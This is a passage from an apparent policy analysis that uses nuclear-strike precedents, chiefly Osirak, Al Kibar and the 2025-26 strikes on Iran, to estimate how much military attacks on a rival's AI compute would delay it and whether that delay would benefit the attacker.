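The broadest comparison covers 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. It finds that peacetime strikes delayed their targets' programs only modestly, and that wartime strikes had less effect because attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. Reiter's review of past strikes is more negative, concluding that they "generally fail," according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* says that states with advanced nuclear capabilities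 may respond to a strike by intensifying their efforts and moving them underground.

The three cases differ in several ways that help to explain their results:

| | Osirak | Al Kibar | Natanz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Iraq's main reactor | Syria's main reactor | 12 percent of the centrifuges |
| Source of replacements | France, which refused | North Korea | Mainly Iran's own production |
| Other ways to continue | Enrichment | None known | The remaining centrifuges |
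| Effort after the attack | Much greater | No known attempt | Rapid repairs |
| Recovery | No new reactor, but close to a bomb by another method after ten years | None known | Production never fell for long; damaged section still incomplete after nine months |

Recovery speed seems to have depended most on whether a state could make replacements at home. Iran replaced hundreds of centrifuges within months despite sanctions, while Iraq and Syria never replaced their reactors. But the loss at Natanz was also much smaller, so the comparison can't show how much of Iran's faster recovery was due to home production. Osirak's history is better evidence, since the project survived damage to its reactor cores in 1979, when France was still willing to help.

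China's Nvidia clusters resemble Osirak in that they depend on a foreign supplier. Its Huawei clusters are closer to Natanz, because scarce memory would limit rebuilding as scarce metals did for Iran. The United States relies heavily on Taiwan's chip factories, which puts it in Iraq's position before 1981, when Iraq's foreign supplier was still willing to deliver.

Determination mattered too, but it could not make up for missing equipment. Iraq increased its scientific staff more than seventeenfold and still had only one working centrifuge nine years after the strike. Its experience suggests that a government may respond to an attack by spending more. If so, the AI estimates that assume a fall in investment are too pessimistic, although the extra money would help only if there were equipment to buy.

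Repeated attacks can also turn a short setback into a long one. During the Second World War, the Allies attacked a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany needed for its planned reactors. Fuhrmann reports that bombing in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. In 1944, Germany tried to move the remaining heavy water and equipment out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them. The AI estimates here assume a single strike.

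Dispersal and secrecy make later attacks harder, but they also slow the program. Iraq hid much of its enrichment work, and according to Fuhrmann, some nuclear facilities escaped damage in 1991 partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. The same trade-off applies to AI clusters, since dispersal makes it harder to train one large model.

The study of 16 attacks finds that the strikes that caused a delay came well before the target state was close to building a bomb. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel struck, whereas a mature program has many. The 2026 strike model shows the same pattern for attacks on chip factories.

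## Checking the estimate against Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Iran had several enrichment plants and decades of experience when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear program in June 2025. The attack disabled nearly all of its known enrichment capacity, so it resembles the loss of most of a state's compute more closely than the older cases do. But Iran's recovery is unfinished, and inspectors have not seen the bombed plants since the attack.

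### Iran's program before the attack

Iran enriched uranium at two plants in Natanz and a deeply buried one at Fordow. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) counts 125 cascades there, which are groups of centrifuges that pass uranium gas from one to the next. Together they contained more than 20,000 centrifuges. The agency estimated Iran's stock of enriched gas on 13 June 2025, the day the attack began:

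| Share of uranium-235 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 184 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 441 kg |

The last row matters most because uranium at 60 percent has already undergone most of the enrichment needed to reach the 90 percent that a weapon needs. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 60 percent has only two for every three. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates that one weapon takes about 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium. By that measure, Iran had enough for almost 12 weapons if it lost nothing in processing. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* puts the number at ten, based on an IAEA yardstick. The 60 percent stock had grown by 32 kilograms in the previous four weeks.

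Inspectors had large gaps in their knowledge before the strikes. Iran had kept them out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they did not know how many spare centrifuges it had. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first.

### What the two campaigns hit

Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Israel also killed many of Iran's nuclear scientists. The IAEA assessed the damage from commercial satellite images:

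| Site | Function | Damage in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Enrichment | Extensive, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls |
| Fordow | Enrichment | Probably very significant |
| Isfahan | Turning uranium into gas, metal and fuel | Several plants damaged, including the area for making uranium metal |
| Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan | Making centrifuges | Two buildings destroyed and two hit |
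| Khondab | Unfinished reactor and heavy water plant | Reactor hit; heavy water plant stopped working |

Satellites cannot show the condition of machines underground. Unnamed officials told CNN soon after the attack that the centrifuges were largely intact. But IAEA director general Rafael Grossi thought it extremely unlikely that any had survived at the three main sites, because the equipment is so sensitive. Iran International reported in September that David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges as destroyed or inoperative.

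The war that began on 28 February 2026 added less damage to Iran's nuclear sites than the 2025 strikes had done. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant, severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab, and hit a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at the Bushehr power station. Israel also struck a uranium-processing plant in late March. The United States concentrated on Iran's leadership, armed forces and arms industry, and some analysts think there were few major nuclear targets left that it could destroy easily and safely.

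### Estimates of the setback

The first estimate to become public was in a leaked US Defense Intelligence Agency report, which Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) described on 25 June. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects several others from the following week. In May 2026, the Miami Herald published a later US intelligence estimate in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

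| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 25 June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months | Setback to the program |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Late June | US intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard | Years | Time to rebuild the three main sites |
| 29 June | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Months | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
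| 2 July | Pentagon | 1–2 years | Setback to the program |
| Mid-2025 | CSIS | 1–3 months, or at least 6–12 | Time to produce enough uranium for one weapon |
| Mid-2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | 9–12 months | Time to build one weapon |

None of these estimates was published with enough evidence for an outsider to check it. CSIS notes that the leaked report was a low-confidence first judgment. The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's spokesman described the delay as "probably closer to two years" without giving evidence. Both governments wanted the operation to look successful. Ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two* cites a CNN report that Israeli officials actually estimated a delay of two years, although the official claim was "many years."

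The nine to 12 months in the last row of the table is the time Iran would need to build a weapon, not the time it lost. Before the attack, the same agencies had estimated that Iran would need three to six months, so the implied delay is about six months. That is closer to the leaked report's estimate than to the Pentagon's.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates are for different goals. Grossi and Gabbard could both be right, because Iran could start enriching again with a few cascades in a small hall long before it had rebuilt three plants. Estimates made before the attack differed for the same reason. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that Israel's intelligence service thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days, while US analysts estimated one to two weeks for the uranium and at least three months for a deliverable weapon.

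CSIS also shows how much depends on the surviving uranium. In its first scenario, Iran can reach its 60 percent stock and has thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere:

1. Installing nine cascades takes about six weeks.
2. Enriching enough uranium for one weapon takes another five to ten days.

In the second scenario, Iran has lost its 20 and 60 percent uranium and has to start from material at 2 to 5 percent:

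1. Rebuilding its capacity to enrich takes six months to a year if its workshops make only 75 to 100 centrifuges a month.
2. Setting up 15 to 20 cascades takes 10 to 12 weeks.
3. Enrichment takes one to two months.

CSIS's "at least" makes its estimate a minimum, and the steps in the second scenario would take 9 to 17 months if none of them overlapped. Neither scenario includes building the weapon. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the location of the uranium hardly matters, because Iran has lost the plant that turns the gas into metal. If replacing that plant takes longer than enrichment, it determines when Iran could build its first bomb, just as a missing transformer can determine when a finished data center opens.

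Analysts also made different assumptions about where Iran would rebuild. According to CSIS, Israeli analysts apparently assumed Iran would abandon the bombed sites and move to new ones, while American analysts assumed it would repair them. Israel reportedly had agents on the ground, whereas the early US and IAEA assessments may have relied more on satellite images and seismic data.

### Reconstruction up to December 2026

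There is no public evidence that Iran has restarted any of the three bombed enrichment plants. WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported in February 2026 that the IAEA had seen activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell what it was for. At Isfahan, the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) describes a new roof on one building and says the building next to it was still in ruins apart from a cleared path. The roof may mean repairs, but it also stops satellites from seeing what happens below.

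Most of the visible construction is at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that Iran began in 2020 about two kilometers from Natanz. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) finds more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado* (OKDiario, 2026) reports that the study's radar images show heavy traffic on all the site's roads since January, and that workers have reinforced the entrances and cleared away piles of excavated earth. The analysts think Iran has probably moved from digging to building inside. They saw no change at Natanz itself.

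The mountain's contents are disputed. Israeli intelligence reportedly told Washington that Iran had moved centrifuges and parts there in the autumn of 2025, but the images do not confirm it. Iran says no nuclear work is taking place there. President Trump said on 26 November 2026 that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" at the site, but that it would "definitely" hit the mountain if it attacked Iran again.

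A second tunnel site is under construction near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometers from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan complex. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that work became visible in December 2025 and that the site had at least four active tunnel entrances by 24 November 2026. Albright's institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Another analyst thinks the site could be a missile base because the entrances resemble those at Iran's other bases.

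### The missing uranium and the inspectors

PISM (2026), a Polish think tank, reports that Grossi said in March 2026 that "more than half" of the highly enriched uranium was at Isfahan. He appears to mean the tunnel complex where Iran stored such material before the attack. PBS reports that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance. The IAEA and Western governments believed in February that most of the uranium was intact, but nobody has verified this since the attack. Inspectors should normally check such uranium every month, according to PBS.

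The agency knows even less about the fourth enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November that says the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location, its status, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had been attacked, but inspectors cannot confirm this.

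In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement that November after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing it. In February 2026, Iran argued that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable." Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

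| Question | Best public evidence | What nobody outside Iran can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Is Iran enriching uranium? | Iranian officials say it has stopped | Whether a hidden plant is running |
| Where is the 60 percent uranium? | Probably more than half at Isfahan | Where the rest is, and whether Iran has moved any |
| How many centrifuges are left? | Those at the three main sites are probably lost | How many Iran had in storage or has made since |
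| What are the new tunnels for? | Heavy construction, with interior work likely at Pickaxe Mountain | What is inside |

By December 2026 Iran had gone more than 17 months without any known enrichment. That falls within the 8 to 20 months estimated above for a country with American growth rates to regain its compute after losing most of its clusters, but it doesn't confirm that estimate. Iran may be enriching in secret, may have chosen to wait, or may have lost time to the second war. The US intelligence estimate of nine to 12 months doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because that period starts when Iran decides to build a weapon, and the estimate can stay the same for a year if Iran never makes that decision.

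### How far the comparison with AI holds

Iran's 60 percent uranium resembles saved model weights because it preserves work that the destroyed machines had already done. If the uranium is accessible, CSIS thinks Iran needs only nine cascades to enrich enough for a weapon, 7 percent of the number it had before the attack, although these would be an advanced type. Similarly, a developer with a checkpoint from a nearly finished training run could complete the run on a fraction of the old chips.

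Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied. A developer can send a full copy of a trillion-weight checkpoint to another city in about three hours, while Iran can only divide its uranium among several places. An attacker can make uranium unusable, without destroying it, by burying the entrance to the tunnel where it is stored, but this would not work against weights if the developer had a copy elsewhere.

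However, a frontier model that sits unused until 2030 will probably be obsolete, while Iran's uranium will be just as useful for a bomb then as it is now, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

| Feature | Iran's enrichment program | Frontier AI effort | Which recovers more easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved work | Uranium, which Iran cannot copy | Weights, which the owner can copy in hours | AI |
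| New machines | Mostly from Iran's own workshops, which the attack also hit | Chips from commercial suppliers, if governments allow the sale | AI |
| Temporary capacity | Nobody rents out centrifuges for a bomb program | Surviving clusters at home and rented ones abroad | AI |
| Electricity | Probably a few hundred kilowatts for one bomb's worth a year | About 400 megawatts for a large cluster | Enrichment |
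| Secrecy | Inspectors have not located a declared plant | Satellites can see the cooling equipment | Enrichment |
| Value of the goal after a delay | About the same | Lower, because rivals keep advancing | Enrichment |

The advantages for AI are smaller for China than for the United States because export limits restrict the chips China can buy and the clusters it can rent.

Iran would need less power than a state rebuilding a frontier AI effort, and could hide its work more easily, because a bomb program needs so little of Iran's former enrichment capacity. A small enrichment plant could run on a few hundred kilowatts, enough for only a few racks of AI chips, and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. A state could also hide a few AI racks, but it could not train a frontier model on them.

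Pickaxe Mountain is also a test of the claim that burying data centers takes too long. Workers started digging in 2020 and seem to have reached the interior only in 2026, which fits the earlier estimate of four to almost seven years for a buried data center. The comparison is loose because work slowed for almost two years from April 2024 and Iran may not have been in a hurry.

The largest difference is that a state rebuilding an AI effort has to catch up with rivals that add compute during the repairs, while the uranium needed for a first bomb stays the same. If Iran had kept up its pace from the last four weeks before the attack, it would have had about 1,080 kilograms of 60 percent uranium by December 2026, enough for about 25 weapons instead of ten. The total might have been lower, because Iran was also using up its 20 percent uranium. Losing that extra production would make little difference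 to a state that wants its first bomb. In AI, a rival whose compute grew 2.7 times a year would have quadrupled its stock in the same 17 months.

Iran has also had to rebuild under the threat of another attack. The second war began eight months after the first, and Cook reports that there was still no peace deal in late November 2026. The threat gives Iran a reason to dig tunnels instead of repairing Natanz, much as it gives Amazon a reason to delay reopening its Gulf sites. A state rebuilding its AI clusters would also have to choose between digging and repairing, but its sites would be harder to hide and it would have less time to dig.

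## Judging whether the delay is worth anything to the attacker

Israel and the United States wanted to keep Iran from building a bomb, so even a short delay helped them. A state that attacks a rival's AI effort could have several aims, and a delay that serves one may be useless for another. The attacker may want to overtake the rival. It may want time to negotiate a treaty or to do safety research, which is work on keeping very capable AI under human control. Or it may hope that the threat of an attack will be enough to deter the rival from racing, and if it has to strike, the threat has already failed.

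### The same delay against two leads

Suppose a rival would reach superintelligence in month 24, and a strike delays the rival by 12 months while the attacker's program continues unharmed.

| | Rival leads by 6 months | Rival leads by 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rival arrives without the strike | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Attacker arrives | Month 30 | Month 42 |
| Rival arrives after the strike | Month 36 | Month 36 |
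| First to arrive after the strike | Attacker, by 6 months | Rival, by 6 months |
| Extra time before anyone arrives | 6 months | 12 months |

The strike puts the attacker ahead of a rival that led by six months, but a rival that led by 18 months still arrives first, and the attacker may gain little from being closer behind. In the economic model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the second half of the capability scale takes about three months, so an attacker six months behind would be less than halfway up when its rival reached the top.

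A lead matters less if its owner needs years to turn it into power. Karl Mueller of RAND expects major states to need more than a few years to work such AI into their economies and armed forces (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues). If he is right, a lead of six or even 18 months would not settle the contest.

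The result is reversed for an attacker that wants time for safety work. If the target has an 18-month lead, the attack delays the arrival of superintelligence by the full 12 months. If the lead is six months, the attack delays it by only six, because the attacker itself reaches superintelligence in month 30. To gain the other six months, the attacker would have to stop its own program too.

Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. If that is still true, a 12-month delay would put China ahead. But a single strike that destroyed 90 percent of American compute would probably delay the United States by two to eight months, which might not erase a six-month lead.

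The leading state could also have a motive to strike. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves as well as to deny them to others. In the example, a leader that delayed its pursuer by 12 months would extend its lead from six months to 18.

### What a threat of delay can achieve

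A state can obtain only limited concessions by threatening delay. Suppose a strike would delay a rival by 12 months and do no other harm, and the rival cares only about its arrival date. If the strike were certain, the rival would refuse any voluntary pause longer than 12 months. If it thought the chance of a strike was 50 percent, it would refuse any pause longer than six months.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote a similar objection from Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, who argue that a state loses essentially as much by halting its program as by having it destroyed in an attack, so the threat gives the state little reason to halt. To deter a rival for longer, an attacker has to threaten harms other than lost time, such as ruined equipment or a wider war. According to the 2026 strike model, attacks on compute cannot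 halt AI development indefinitely if the victim is determined to continue.

### Why the time may be worth little

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would delay the victim, since the victim could rebuild its data centers or train elsewhere. This uncertainty makes the threat of an attack less credible, because the attacker would risk severe retaliation for an uncertain gain. They point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

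In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the objections he made with Rehman and Mueller. He says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The strike model's author puts the number at several dozen, but agrees that a campaign on that scale against a nuclear-armed state would be enormously difficult.

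Mazarr also expects intelligence about a rival's progress to be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates acceptable AI from dangerous AI. In what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might attack by mistake.

The attacker may also have less to fear from a rival's AI lead than it thinks. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force major concessions from it, because the rival's surviving nuclear forces could still do unacceptable harm. If Fearon is right, a strike would delay something the attacker could have lived with. But a government that believed its nuclear forces were about to become useless might attack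 anyway.

According to the analysis behind the strike model, using force also makes the time gained less valuable. The victim now knows that the attacker is an immediate threat, so it has less reason to be generous if it wins the race. It will probably also move its AI work to hardened sites under military or intelligence control and concentrate on abilities that could defeat the attacker. Its safety researchers would have more months to work, but the people running the program would be less interested in caution.

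Whether safety work is worth a strike also depends on the risk of war. IAPS published an analysis by Oscar Delaney that weighs the badness of a nuclear war against the chance of solving the control problem and the value of the future that would follow. A simple version gives a break-even point:

Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war = 1 − (chance of solving the problem without the strike ÷ chance with it)

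If the extra time raised the chance of keeping control of AI from 50 to 60 percent, the strike would do more harm than good if the risk of it causing a nuclear war were above 17 percent. If the chance rose only to 52 percent, that limit would be about 4 percent. This calculation counts a nuclear war as equally bad as losing control of AI, and it leaves out who wins the race. Nobody knows how much a year of delay would improve the odds, and a year spent in a secret military program could make them worse.

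### The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. They give three main reasons:

- The threat raises the rival's costs. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research, even if no attack comes.
- Limited attacks signal resolve. They show that the attacker is alarmed and prepared to go further, and so give both sides a chance to negotiate before a larger strike.
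- The threat can steer a rival away from the riskiest methods. Hendrycks and Khoja would aim it at what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. A rival might then choose a slower method that people can supervise.

They also say that their critics blame deterrence for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war whether or not states adopted their proposals for agreed limits and inspections. They reject the demand for precise red lines as well. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be.

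This reply rebuts the claim that sabotage is pointless unless it ends a project. However, it mostly concerns threats and limited attacks, so it gives little reason to value the delay from destroying most of a country's compute. The critics show that such a strike would be hard to threaten credibly and dangerous to carry out, but they don't show that the delay would have no value. A state six months behind could gain a great deal from delaying its rival by a year if it escaped retaliation.

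Hardening can be defensive, which weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a rival that hardens its program and refuses to negotiate will have confirmed its hostile intentions. Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersal as ways to keep the peace. So do Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, who want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to restrict the pace of progress. A government could bury a data center because it feared attack, and its rival could take the excavation as a reason to attack.

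To steer a rival away from recursion, an attacker also needs to know how the rival does its research. Satellite images can reveal a data center, but not whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments run there.

### Striking early or late

An early strike can delay a program for longer, especially if it hits the chip supply. But at that stage the attacker has little evidence that the program will ever produce anything dangerous. The following numbers are invented to show the trade-off:

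| | Early strike | Late strike |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 24 months | 6 months |
| Chance that the program would have reached superintelligence | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Average delay to a real threat | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Chance of attacking a program that would have failed | 80 percent | 20 percent |

The two strikes have the same average benefit, but the early attacker is four times as likely to risk a war over a program that would have failed. It would also have more trouble convincing its own public, its allies and the victim that the attack was necessary.

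An attacker that acts late may run out of time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They reply that most projections give months to years. Delaney observes that very fast progress would take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. A strike is therefore possible and tempting only if progress falls between those extremes.

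Even then, the right month to strike would be hard to identify. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude "led" rose to about a quarter within six months. A rival that waited for that share to reach 100 percent might act too late, and any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, an attacker might never see a clear moment to strike.

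### Striking again

An attacker that gains too little from one strike can keep attacking, which produces the longest delays in the strike model. The table compares a single strike that destroys 90 percent of the victim's compute with the same strike followed by a year of monthly attacks, each destroying 90 percent of the victim's new compute. It assumes that the victim's compute would have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year without the attacks, and that deliveries otherwise continue as planned.

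| Compute the goal needs | Delay from one strike | Delay from a year of strikes |
|---|---|---|
| The old stock | 7.8 months | 14.9 months |
| 2.5 times the old stock | 3.7 months | 8.2 months |
| 5 times the old stock | 2.0 months | 4.8 months |

A year of further attacks adds only about three to seven months to the delay, because the chips that arrive after the campaign soon outnumber those it destroyed. The attacker would have to keep striking for as long as it wanted the delay to last, which amounts to a permanent war. Such a campaign would also make it much harder to negotiate peace later, according to the strike model paper.

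The nuclear precedents are a poor guide to whether an attacker could sustain repeated strikes. Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states attacked their programs, whereas the United States and China have them now. Fearon argues that a nuclear state can answer coercion over a vital interest by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few weapons. So although repeated strikes offer the longest delay in theory, they are the option an attacker is least likely to be able to complete.

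### How the victim would respond

The victim could pool its surviving compute in one national project, which might offset much of the delay. The attacker would then face a single government program with a military purpose instead of several companies with customers and public products. An attack can also strengthen a government's determination, as when Iraq pursued a much larger secret nuclear program after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

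Secrecy and dispersal would make a treaty harder to reach, because each side would need to verify the other's compliance. For those who favor mutual vulnerability, Delaney suggests building data centers far from cities and stopping short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and sabotage it with fewer deaths. A government that had already been attacked would have little reason to take these steps, since they would make another attack easier. Mueller notes that a state could instead place its facilities near civilians to make an attack more likely to escalate.

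It might also strike back at the attacker's own AI industry. The attacker then gains only the difference between the two delays:

Rival's new lead = its old lead − the delay to the rival + the delay to the attacker

If retaliation set the attacker back eight months in the first example, the rival would keep a lead of two months instead of falling six months behind. Mueller doubts that the threat of such an exchange would always deter a state that was losing the race. He and his RAND colleagues compare such a state to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

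China would probably lose that exchange. If it attacked the United States and each country lost 90 percent of its compute and 90 percent of its chip deliveries, the United States would fall about 28 months behind its old schedule and China about 43, at the growth rates estimated earlier and without pooling or better algorithms. A six-month American lead would grow to 21 months. If China attacked the factories that supply the United States, it would also lose some of its own Nvidia chips before any retaliation.

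An attacker could try to avoid retaliation by hiding its role. Mueller thinks that this might work for a covert cyberattack or act of sabotage, but that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Attacks small enough to deny usually do less damage, so an attacker has to choose between a long delay and a good chance of escaping blame.

Domestic politics could push the victim toward or away from a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney expect some politicians to describe negotiation as weakness or surrender to blackmail, while opponents of war might press for even a bad settlement. Delaney thinks that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that the government could present a slowdown as its own safety decision. He adds that the United States would be more willing to slow down if China accepted limits too. An attacker that wanted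 a treaty would therefore have to give up the chance to overtake the victim.

### Delaney's probabilities

Delaney has put numbers on the main steps of the argument, assuming China is the attacker. The numbers are his own judgments and are not derived from data.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70 percent |
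| China acts, and its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 percent |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60 percent |
| All three | About 25 percent |

The result is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Raising each by ten percentage points would give a total of 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent. Delaney also notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

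The six-month threshold is hard to reach by attacking data centers alone. For a goal that needs 2.5 times the old stock of compute, losing 90 percent of American compute would cause a delay of less than four months if deliveries continued. China would probably have to disrupt the chip supply as well, attack repeatedly, or frighten away enough investment to slow rebuilding.

Delaney's figures also imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks and causes the six-month delay. In two-fifths of those cases, or about 17 percent overall, the United States does not back down. China would then have gained its six months, but the United States would still be racing and perhaps at war with it.
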